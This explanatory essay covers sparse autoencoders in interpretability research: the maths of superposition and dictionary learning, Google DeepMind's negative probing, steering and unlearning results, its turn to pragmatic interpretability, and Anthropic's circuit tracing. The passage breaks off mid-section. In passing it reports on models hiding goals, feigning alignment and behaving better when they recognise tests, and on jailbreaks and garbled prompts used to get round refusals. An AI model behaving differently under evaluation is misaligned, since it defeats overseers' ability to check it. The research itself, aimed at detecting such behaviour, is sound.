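# Whether negative results count against an alignment agenda or only against one method

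## Methods, assumptions and agendas, and how sparse autoencoders fit in

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Most of its researchers work within a research agenda, a long-running line of work with an aim and a reason to think it is achievable. One such agenda is interpretability, whose aim is to understand what happens inside a model well enough to check that the model is safe. Researchers pursue an agenda through methods, which are techniques that they can replace while keeping the aim. When a method gives disappointing results, they have to decide whether the technique is immature, the assumption that made it look sensible is false, or the aim itself is out of reach.

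Researchers are divided on this question in the case of the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool for breaking a language model's internal activity into pieces that people can read. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that they were deprioritising SAE research. Anthropic, whose researchers had done much to make SAEs popular, kept using and developing them. Both groups are competent and knew the published results. Whether negative results count against the agenda or only against one method depends on how far a failure generalises beyond the attempt that failed.

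### Four levels at which a failure can count

| Level | What it is | In the case of the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | One particular attempt | One trained SAE, with its size, training data and settings |
| Method | The technique in all its variants | Sparse dictionary learning, the family to which SAEs belong |
| Core assumption | A claim about the world that must be true for the method to succeed | A model's internal activity is a sum of features that researchers can recover |
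| Agenda | The aim, and the reason to think it reachable | Understanding models from the inside well enough to check their safety |

A failure in one row of this table is more likely to affect the rows above it than the rows below. If the core assumption is false, no choice of size or training data will make an SAE a sound way to find a model's true features. But a method can be sound even if a particular SAE is badly trained. An agenda can also survive the failure of a core assumption if another method doesn't depend on it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, treats dictionary learning as one family of techniques among several. It also lists some aims, such as monitoring a model for dangerous reasoning or predicting how it will act in new situations, without reference to any technique.

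### Neurons, features and superposition

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, or neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, commonly the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output is the neuron's activation. For a given piece of text, the activations of a layer form a list of numbers, or vector, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron. Researchers can record all these numbers, but have trouble knowing what they mean.

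Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to more than one feature. A feature is a property of the input or of the model's reasoning that the model represents internally. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) give the example of a neuron in an image model that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. They also found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to web servers). An observer therefore learns rather little from seeing that a polysemantic neuron is active.

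One explanation is superposition: the network represents more features than it has neurons, by storing them as overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the idea in networks small enough to understand completely. The case of three features and two dimensions needs only school geometry. Give each feature an arrow of length 1 in the plane, with 120 degrees between any two: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To store an input, the network adds up the arrows of the features that are present. To read a feature back, it measures how far the stored point lies along that feature's arrow (the dot product of the two) and applies a ReLU. In symbols,

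$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx + b),$$

where $x$ lists the strengths of the three features, the columns of $W$ are the arrows, $x'$ is what the network reads back, and $b$ is an adjustment that is zero in this example.

If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the stored point is (1, 0) and the three raw readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU turns the two negative readings into zero, so recovery is perfect. If the first two features are present together, the point is (0.5, 0.87) and the raw readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the right features are recovered, but at half strength. If all three are present, the arrows cancel and all three readings are zero.

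Storing features this way therefore helps only when they are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time. Suppose each of the three appears independently on one input in a hundred. Among 10,000 inputs, about 294 will contain exactly one feature and about 3 will contain two or more, so the triangle will cause errors on about 3 inputs. Giving two features a dimension each and dropping the third would cause errors on about 100. When features were common, the networks that Elhage and colleagues trained kept the most important ones and ignored the others. As features became rarer, the networks stored more of them. Large models have much more room for this because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as the essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* explains.

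If the two coordinates of the triangle are neurons, the first responds to all three features and the second to two, so both are polysemantic. But polysemanticity doesn't imply superposition. Researchers observe polysemanticity, and superposition is a hypothesis about its cause. Two features stored at right angles to each other, but rotated 45 degrees from the neurons, also make both neurons respond to both features, without any superposition.

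Bricken and colleagues give a less obvious example. In it, one neuron is either on or off, and four features that never occur together each call for a different next word. If the neuron comes on for only one feature, the network predicts perfectly in that case and must guess among three words in the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it comes on for two features, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two features, although nothing overlaps. How much of the polysemanticity in real models comes from superposition is still in dispute. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs, and Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, quoted in *I Can See Everything*, attributes the early examples to other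 causes.

### The sparse autoencoder

If superposition does hold, the task is to recover the arrows from recorded activations without knowing in advance what they are or how many there are. Mathematicians know this as dictionary learning: rewriting each item of data as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list. An SAE does it with a small network of two layers, which researchers train on the activations of the model they want to study. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, with the symbols slightly simplified, the encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a set of numbers $f_i$, one for each unit of the SAE:

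$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i).$$

These units are the latents. Each has its own learned weights $w_i$ and threshold $b_i$, and it stays at zero unless $x$ points far enough in the direction to which it responds. The decoder then tries to rebuild $x$ from the latents that are active:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i\, d_i.$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction that belongs to latent $i$, its entry in the dictionary, and $c$ is a constant starting point. Training adjusts all these quantities to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over a very large number of activation vectors:

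$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \lVert d_i \rVert.$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which measures how much the SAE's output differs from its input. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows in proportion to the strength $f_i$ of each active latent. The penalty multiplies each $f_i$ by $\lVert d_i \rVert$, the length of the latent's direction, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without changing its output by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$ to match. The researcher chooses $\lambda$, which sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy.

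The triangle shows why the penalty matters. An SAE could rebuild the point (−0.5, 0.87) exactly from two latents that point along the axes, with strengths 0.5 and 0.87, for a total of 1.37. It could also rebuild the point exactly from one latent that points along the second feature's arrow, with strength 1 and therefore a smaller penalty. Over many examples, this difference pushes the dictionary towards the features' arrows, if the data has such features.

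Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents. Templeton and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models, with up to about 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 of these were active on any one token (a word or part of a word). Latents come without names, so a researcher reads the passages on which a latent is most active and proposes a description, such as "mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge". The researcher then checks whether changing the latent's strength alters the model's output in a way that fits the description. Anthropic's papers call the latents "features". It is useful to keep the two words separate, because the point at issue is whether a latent corresponds to anything the model uses.

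The equations also show what the core assumption contains. Because the decoder only adds directions, the method assumes that features combine by addition, which researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. Sharkey and colleagues separate a weak version, in which some concepts are directions, from a strong one, in which all of them are. Using more dictionary entries than there are dimensions assumes superposition. The penalty assumes that the true features are sparse and that sparse descriptions are the ones people can read. Many people also hoped that the model contained what Smith and colleagues describe as a "canonical set of true concepts", which a good enough tool could find. An SAE could be useful for some purposes if only the weak version is true, but a full inventory of a model's concepts needs something much closer to the strong one.

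Suppose a researcher searches a dictionary for a latent that tracks harmful requests and finds none. Sharkey and colleagues note that the training text may have contained too few conversations or the dictionary may have been too small, both of which are faults of one implementation. They also note that the model may not treat harmful requests as a single concept, in which case the SAE is working as intended. Or the concept could be present in a form that no sum of directions can capture, which would count against the core assumption. The researcher would see the same missing latent in every case. Smith and colleagues themselves say it is extremely hard to distinguish fundamental problems from fixable ones.

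### Linear probes and steering vectors

Two older and much simpler techniques also work with directions in activation space. A linear probe is a classifier that detects one known concept. To build one, a researcher labels texts by whether they contain the concept, records the model's activations $x$ on each, and fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot x + b$ is positive when the concept is present and negative when it is absent. A popular guide, *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, gives the example of a model with three neurons whose activations average (0.8, 0, 0.35) when the subject is cats. If $w$ is that average, $w \cdot x$ is about 0.67 for a new text with activations (0.7, 0.1, 0.3) and about 0.12 for one with (0.1, 0.9, 0.1), so a cut-off between those values separates the two texts.

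A steering vector is a direction used to change a model's activations rather than to measure how far they point that way. The researcher adds or subtracts a multiple of the direction while the model is running and observes how the behaviour changes. A common way to obtain the direction is to average the activations over each of two contrasting sets of texts and subtract one average from the other.

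Every SAE latent also supplies a direction that can be used for detection or steering. Probes and steering vectors are therefore natural baselines, simpler techniques that SAEs must beat to show their worth. They also take very little compute. A linear probe on a layer of 10,000 neurons has 10,001 parameters. Bricken and colleagues estimated that an SAE for a layer of that size, with a hundred latents per neuron, would have about 20 billion parameters and might take more compute to train than the original model.

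Probes also have weaknesses. A probe may detect something that only correlates with the concept in the labelled examples, and even an accurate probe does not prove that the model uses the information it detects. As Sharkey and colleagues point out, a probe also finds only concepts that somebody was already looking for, and this more basic limitation mattered most to advocates of SAEs.

### Why a list of concepts seemed worth having

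A model might pick up a goal during training that its developers neither intended nor suspect, and still behave well whenever they test it. Developers won't train a probe for a goal they haven't thought of. An SAE could still find it, because no one has to choose the entries in its dictionary beforehand. If the goal is one of the model's features and the SAE has found it, it will be in the dictionary along with the features for bridges and HTTP requests, and a person or another AI system going through the entries could come across it.

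Elhage and colleagues set out this hope before anyone had applied SAEs to a large language model. They wanted to go through all of a model's features, both to catch "unknown unknowns" and as a step towards showing that a model will never do certain things. They expected even a safe model to have a feature for deception, since any model that represents the world must represent the unpleasant parts of it. The claim they had in mind was that no feature related to deceptive behaviour takes part in certain circuits (groups of connected features that carry out a computation). Templeton and colleagues reported latents for lying, power-seeking and dangerous knowledge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and similarly cautioned that a model with a latent for lying may be unable to lie, or may be able to but never do so.

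A claim about all of a model's features requires a nearly complete list of them. A dictionary that covers 90% of the features could be an excellent tool for finding the cause of an odd answer, but it couldn't rule out a hidden goal, because the goal might be among the features it misses.

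## Google DeepMind's reading: judge the method by what it can do

Nobody has a list of the features that a language model really uses, so nobody can check an SAE's dictionary against one. Researchers had mostly measured progress by reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity, which shows only how well an SAE meets its training objective. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with hard problems, such as finding out whether a model is only pretending to be aligned, they should already make something possible that wasn't possible before. So they looked for a task that other people cared about, that they could describe without mentioning interpretability, and on which they expected SAEs to do better than simpler methods.

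### Detecting harmful requests

The team chose the task of detecting when a user asks a chat model for help with something harmful. A linear probe trained for this might partly detect something that merely correlates with harm in the training examples, such as length. A probe that can use only a few SAE latents has fewer chances to make this mistake. They therefore expected such probes to do better than ordinary ones out of distribution (on data unlike the training data), even if ordinary probes did better on familiar data.

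The harmful training requests came from HarmBench, a standard collection, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The researchers disguised some of the harmful requests with jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's refusals. They used four jailbreaks in training and two others in the out-of-distribution test, which also drew on different prompt collections. Both sets included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous-sounding text. A harmful request counted as harmful whether or not the model complied. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples (used to choose between settings) and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples.

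The team used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with about nine billion parameters, and got its most reliable results from activations at layer 20. They compared an ordinary linear probe with probes that used the best single latent and probes that used 2 to 50 latents.

Their measure was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a harmful prompt with a harmless one, and the classifier ranks five correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The measure does not depend on the score at which a developer decides to raise an alarm.

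The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 out of distribution. Single latents did much worse and could not fit the training examples. Probes with about 20 latents fitted the training data and did nearly perfectly on new examples of the same kind, but they did clearly worse than the linear probe out of distribution, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

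They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructed activations instead of the originals. The score fell by only about 0.002 on familiar data but by 0.048 out of distribution, where the probes ranked about one pair in 20 wrongly instead of one in 1,000. These probes weren't limited to a few latents, so that limit can't explain the drop. The SAE's reconstruction had lost information that the original linear probe was using.

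A fault in how these particular SAEs were trained accounts for only part of their shortfall against the linear probe. They came from Gemma Scope, a public collection that the team had released in 2024, and the team had trained them on general text formatted as user prompts, with none of the chat model's own replies. Fine-tuning them on real chat data closed about half the gap to the probe. Training new SAEs on chat data from scratch did about as well, and several variations on the fine-tuning made no significant difference.

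SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. When the researchers looked at which latents best separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, they found one that seemed to respond to question marks. The harmful prompts were all instructions, so only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed this and other accidental differences before running the final comparison. The linear probe would presumably have learned the same shortcuts, so the SAEs had improved the results of the competing method. The team was not sure it would have noticed the problem using linear probes alone.

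Smith and colleagues offered four explanations for the result, ranging from badly learned latents to the possibility that harmful intent is not a simple concept. They guessed that several applied. They called the result disheartening but said it would not have changed their plans by itself. They also relied on studies of probing, steering and unlearning by other groups, some of which included members of the team.

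### Probing on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. They tested SAE probes under normal conditions and under four difficult ones: few training examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. They expected a dictionary of meaningful concepts to help most under the difficult conditions.

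A researcher who tries many SAE probes and reports whichever does best on the test data will find some that win by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the best method for each task by its score on validation data, and only then measured it on the test data. They did this once with five standard methods and once with SAE probes added to the five. The difference between the two test scores is what SAEs add to the tools a practitioner already has. (With wrong labels or a changed test set, validation scores are a poor guide, so there they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, a standard linear probe.)

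With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes gave no overall advantage in any of the four difficult conditions either. A probe with few latents can also fail to generalise. For example, the best latent for detecting the phrase "living room" detected something narrower than its automatically generated description, which mentioned living rooms. It scored 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

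Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset, about the misuse of biology. They had used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used its value on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the Anthropic approach on 60 of their datasets, the share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. When they also let the ordinary probes combine information from the whole text, the share fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels, who had wanted SAEs to win, describe this as a pattern in which SAEs looked promising at first but lost their advantage once the two researchers built a strong enough baseline.

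They also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs had lower reconstruction error at the same sparsity, but they were only slightly better for probing, and the difference was not statistically significant. This counts against the view that SAEs are merely immature, since more than a year of progress on the usual measure had brought little improvement in probing.

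Kantamneni and colleagues cautioned that probing is a proxy for usefulness, and that even a dictionary of a model's true features might help only a little. A commenter on their post pointed out that they had used the same layer for every task. If the model has no simple representation of a concept at that layer, even a perfect SAE will fail there, while an ordinary probe can still combine many weak clues. Another participant agreed that this favoured ordinary probes somewhat, but doubted that it made a big difference, and thought the results mattered little to anyone who wanted SAEs only for discovering features.

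### Steering and unlearning

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested both detection and steering. They took 500 concepts from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents and had a language model write examples with and without each concept, 144 per concept for training. For steering, they gave the model an ordinary instruction and tried to make it work the concept into its answer. Another language model then gave the answer 0, 1 or 2 for each of three qualities: how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three,

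$$S = \frac{3}{1/a + 1/b + 1/c},$$

which punishes a low score on any of them. An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 1 gets 1.2, and an answer with a zero gets zero. This matters because strong steering can easily produce text that is full of the concept and otherwise useless.

The table gives average results over two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights.

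| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Prompting was by far the best way to steer, and a simple difference between averages beat SAEs on both tasks. But SAEs steered better than linear probes. The last two rows also show that much of the SAEs' trouble with detection came from the automatic descriptions of their latents. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples instead to find the best latent, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. (A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so detection was a fairly easy test.) They accepted that poor descriptions partly explained the SAEs'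 results. However, a better choice of latent did not improve steering.

More than a year after the team's decision, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) published a partial rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?*. They looked for latents that were active on posts with a particular tag on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums whose users tag their posts by topic. They kept the 50 best matches between a latent and a tag and used those latents to steer the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. On several forums, the results were about as good as the LoRA score Wu and colleagues had reported, but worse than prompting.

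This is good evidence that AxBench understated what well-chosen latents can do. But Jørgensen and Hansen steered towards concepts for which they had already found a good latent. A developer usually starts with a concept and needs the dictionary to contain it, and this result doesn't show how often it will.

For unlearning, the team cited *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), in which Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge from two small Gemma models. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions. To exclude lucky guesses, they used only questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, which left 172 of 1,273 questions for one of the models.

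Setting a biology-related latent to zero had no noticeable effect, but forcing it to a negative value whenever it became active worked better. One experiment used a latent that responded to text about evolution and natural selection, and a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. As the latent's value fell to about −20, the model went from more than 99% confidence in the right answer to more than 99% confidence in a wrong one. It answered incorrectly in 19 of the 24 possible orders of the answer choices, with no loss of performance on unrelated questions.

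Removing more of the knowledge required intervening on several latents at once, which increased the side effects. Farrell and colleagues compared the method with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, a fine-tuning technique that disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text while trying to preserve them on other text. For a similar amount of unlearning, the SAE method did more damage to the model's answers on subjects such as geography and US history, but seemed to do less damage to its predictions of ordinary web text. They concluded that SAEs or the way of intervening on them would have to change a great deal for the method to succeed. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), published the same month as the team's announcement, reports success with a version of the intervention.

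### From the results to the decision

Smith and colleagues did not think that any one of these failures was strong evidence, because nobody yet knew which tasks suited SAEs, and a tool that is bad at detecting harmful requests could still be good at something more important. But they argued that if SAEs really were a big step forward, then after so many researchers had put so much work into them, "it should not be so hard to find compelling scenarios where they beat baselines". The clear successes that they knew of were mostly in narrow settings. In one, researchers had used SAEs to stop a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text), a simple concept that an SAE's dictionary is likely to contain. Smith and colleagues also saw some promise in other uses, such as auditing models and generating hypotheses about collections of text.

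The strength of this argument depends partly on how independent the failures were, and they were less independent than the number of papers suggests. Members of the DeepMind team co-wrote the studies of probing and unlearning. All the studies used Gemma models, mostly with SAEs from Gemma Scope, so a defect specific to that collection could have affected them all. However, Kantamneni and colleagues got the same main results with another group's SAEs on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Smith and colleagues also mention work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception.

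The team decided to stop prioritising research on understanding and improving SAEs, at least in the short term, but to keep using them as one tool among others. It thought that SAEs and related techniques were unlikely to transform interpretability soon, and "plausibly never" would, and that the field had probably invested too much in them. The related techniques include transcoders, which imitate the computation of part of a model rather than reconstructing its activations.

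Smith and colleagues expected SAEs to remain useful for investigating mysterious behaviour, and they did not think everyone should stop working on them. They made no confident prediction about future SAEs because they found it so hard to tell fixable faults from fundamental ones. They encouraged researchers to study the known faults and try to correct them, and said the team might return to SAEs if there were a particularly important and tractable research direction or real progress on the main faults.

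Of the four levels, the team had therefore lowered its confidence mainly in the method. It also doubted part of the core assumption, because it was unsure whether models contain a single set of "true concepts". But it kept the agenda. It still described interpreting the concepts in a model's activations as a crucial problem, and it planned to study how models differ from one another, what happens inside models trained to deceive, and how models reason at length before they answer.

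### The turn away from complete reverse-engineering

The team went further nine months later in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), saying it had moved away from ambitious interpretability, which aims to understand completely or almost completely how a network computes what it does. It now favoured pragmatic interpretability, which means using whatever technique works and judging it by proxy tasks that researchers can measure on today's models and that should track a goal for future ones. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had already stopped expecting to reverse-engineer models completely by July 2025, when Rob Wiblin interviewed him. Wiblin's summary suggests a more modest target of picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and covering the gaps with other techniques.

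Some of the team's reasons had little to do with SAEs. Models had become capable enough to show behaviour worth studying, such as recognising when someone is testing them. They also increasingly worked through long chains of reasoning and used outside tools, which made their computation harder to explain completely. And when a researcher disables one part of a network, other parts often compensate, which makes it hard to tell what the disabled part was doing.

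The team's main case study was its own work on SAEs. It had spent much of 2024 on them and now thought it had made serious tactical mistakes. For months it had tried to lower reconstruction error without knowing how low the error had to be or what a partial improvement meant, and the error showed "no signs of going away". The team thought it learned far more once it began to ask what SAEs could do, and it doubted that it could have reached a confident decision otherwise.

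It also drew on a case from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests, partly because it could often tell that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. SAEs did no better, although people had worked on them for years, partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions.

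In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the post came out, Nanda said that SAEs do worse than linear probes and steering vectors when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, but are "actually pretty great" when researchers don't know what is happening and need ideas. The team's examples of discovery included finding latents that show whether a model knows facts about a person or thing, and extracting a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model.

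The main hope for SAEs had been discovery, but nearly all the comparisons began with a concept that somebody had already chosen: harmful intent, living rooms, hazardous biology. For that use, a labelled dataset was always likely to be a strong alternative. The team could accept this and still keep to its decision to stop work on SAEs, because its reason was that they were not useful enough to justify so much of the field's effort, not that they were useless. People can agree about every result and still disagree with that judgement if they value discovery more or expect SAEs to improve.

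The team was similarly restrained about ambitious interpretability, which aims to reverse-engineer models completely. It could not rule out that this would succeed with more time and investment, and it did not say that others should stop. It called the aim one bet among several and argued that one more researcher would probably do more good by working on tasks relevant to safety. But it wanted everyone to judge ambitious work by the same standard, results on tasks, which many people who pursue that work would not accept.

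On 19 December 2025, in the same month as this change of strategy, the team released *Gemma Scope 2*, a collection of SAEs and transcoders for every layer of every Gemma 3 model, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. To make it, the team stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total. As far as Google DeepMind knew, it was the largest open set of interpretability tools that any AI laboratory had released. It included tools for the chat versions of the models, which had been a weak point in the harmful-intent study.

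The release is fairly consistent with the March decision, because the team had always said it would keep SAEs as a tool. It also used the Matryoshka technique, a change to the training loss that Smith and colleagues had singled out as promising. According to Google DeepMind, this technique helps SAEs detect more useful concepts and corrects certain flaws in the original Gemma Scope. It probably would not have changed the March results, since a Matryoshka SAE was the newest of the eight designs that Kantamneni and colleagues had compared.

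In 2026 the team has mostly started from particular models and their behaviour. It has traced many of the safety-relevant properties of Gemini, Google's main family of models, to one stage of training, and has built simple AI agents that look for differences in behaviour between models. In June it published *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), a study of a single model.

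## Anthropic's reading: an imperfect method worth continuing

In March 2025, the same month Google DeepMind's team moved away from SAEs, Anthropic published its most ambitious work with related tools. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) called the existing forms of dictionary learning "an imperfect way of identifying features" but thought the results clear enough to build on. Their paper and a companion study came out on 27 March and must have been nearly finished before DeepMind's announcement, so they were not a reply to it. The best evidence of how Anthropic viewed the negative results is what its researchers published and what they chose to work on afterwards.

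### Tracing how a model reaches an answer

An SAE shows which concepts are active at one point in a model, but not what made them active or what effect they have later on. Claude, like other large language models, is a transformer, a network that alternates between attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process the information at each token. Every layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers read from. A path from a latent in one layer to a latent in a later one can pass through several MLPs. In an MLP, the effect of each input depends on all the others, so it is hard to tell how much of the later latent's activity comes from the earlier one.

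A transcoder gets round the problem by standing in for the MLP. It takes the same input and learns to predict the output, using a large set of latents of which only a few are active at once. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the strengths of that layer's latents $a^{\ell}$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ are

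$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}.$$

JumpReLU works like ReLU, except that it also turns small positive numbers into zero. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and true outputs, summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. For each latent the penalty is $\lambda \tanh(c\, \lVert W_i \rVert\, a_i)$, where $W_i$ collects all the latent's output directions, $a_i$ is its activation, and $c$ is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty hardly increases when an already strongly active latent becomes stronger. The total penalty is therefore closer to a count of active latents than the one Templeton and colleagues used, which kept growing with activation strength.

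The team trained cross-layer transcoders on a small model with 18 layers and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. The largest transcoders had 10 million latents for the small model and 30 million for Haiku. The team then replaced the small model's MLPs with the transcoder's predictions. They tested the altered model on varied prompts that the original had gotten right with less than 80% confidence, and its most likely next token matched the original's on half of them. That match rate is impressive for a network in which an error in any layer affects all the later ones, but it is too low to treat the altered model as the original.

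To study a particular prompt, they therefore corrected the substitute. They fixed the attention patterns (which tokens the model draws information from) and the factors that rescale activations at their values in the original model, and they added back whatever the transcoder had missed. With these corrections the output matches the original exactly. The match is guaranteed, so it is no evidence that the substitute works as the model does. Its purpose is to give a description of the computation in which every direct effect of one latent on another is a simple product:

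$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}.$$

Here $a_s$ is the strength of the source latent, $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of its connection to the target, and the target's input is the sum of its contributions. Suppose a "say Austin" latent receives contributions from a "Texas" latent with strength 2 and connection weight 0.6, and from a "say a capital" latent with strength 3 and connection weight 0.4. Each contributes 1.2. If the correction for what the transcoder missed adds 0.6, the total is 3, of which a fifth is unexplained.

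An attribution graph is a map of these contributions, running from the tokens of the prompt through the active latents to the possible next tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. The researchers can usually remove 90% of the nodes while losing about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections may remain. They then group related latents by hand and draw a simplified diagram.

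In the companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the technique to Haiku. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph had a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" and from there, together with "capital", to "say Austin". It also had a shortcut that skipped Texas. Because a graph describes the substitute, the researchers tested it by changing activations in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents and left "say a capital" almost unchanged, which matched the graph. When they replaced the Texas latents with California latents, found using a similar question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

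Their most surprising result came from a rhyming couplet. They gave Haiku the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the graph, latents for the sound of "it" were already feeding into latents for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line had begun, and these helped determine its last word. The researchers had expected improvisation, with latents for sound and meaning combining at the last word, because a language model produces one token at a time.

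The researchers then suppressed the latents for "rabbit" and "habit" and strengthened one for "green", which changed the ending only if they did it at the line break. The planned word also influenced the words before it, as the "rabbit" latents promoted the comparison that begins with "like". In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a planned word at the line break made the model end on that word 70% of the time. However, the researchers found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. In the others, either the model had not planned or the transcoder had missed the plan.

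A linear probe could have detected "rabbit" at the line break, but only if someone had thought to look for it there. The researchers had expected the model not to plan its rhymes ahead, and the graph showed that it did. Nanda, too, thinks SAEs are useful for this kind of discovery, and DeepMind's tests of detection and steering provide little evidence about that use.

### How much the graphs leave out

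Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even those cover only a small fraction of what happens in the model.

Much of the loss is reconstruction error. For the largest transcoders it was 11.5% on the small model and 21.7% on Haiku. It appears on a graph as error nodes, which affect other nodes but whose own causes can't be traced. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware in garbled spelling and scrambled capitals, Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes. The graph showed the latents connected with refusal but not what had activated them. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the prompt was unlike the transcoder's training data, but safety researchers would particularly want to understand attempts to get round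 a model's refusals.

Other failures come from holding attention fixed. Haiku correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, where option B was 1945. The graph traced its answer to the letter B in the question but did not show the interesting step, which was how the model had picked out 1945. That step depends on where attention goes, which the graph takes as given. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

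Larger dictionaries do not solve every problem either. The team collected 12 prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Latents also became more specialised as the transcoder grew. Researchers can group the specialised latents by hand, but this takes a lot of work and probably loses information.

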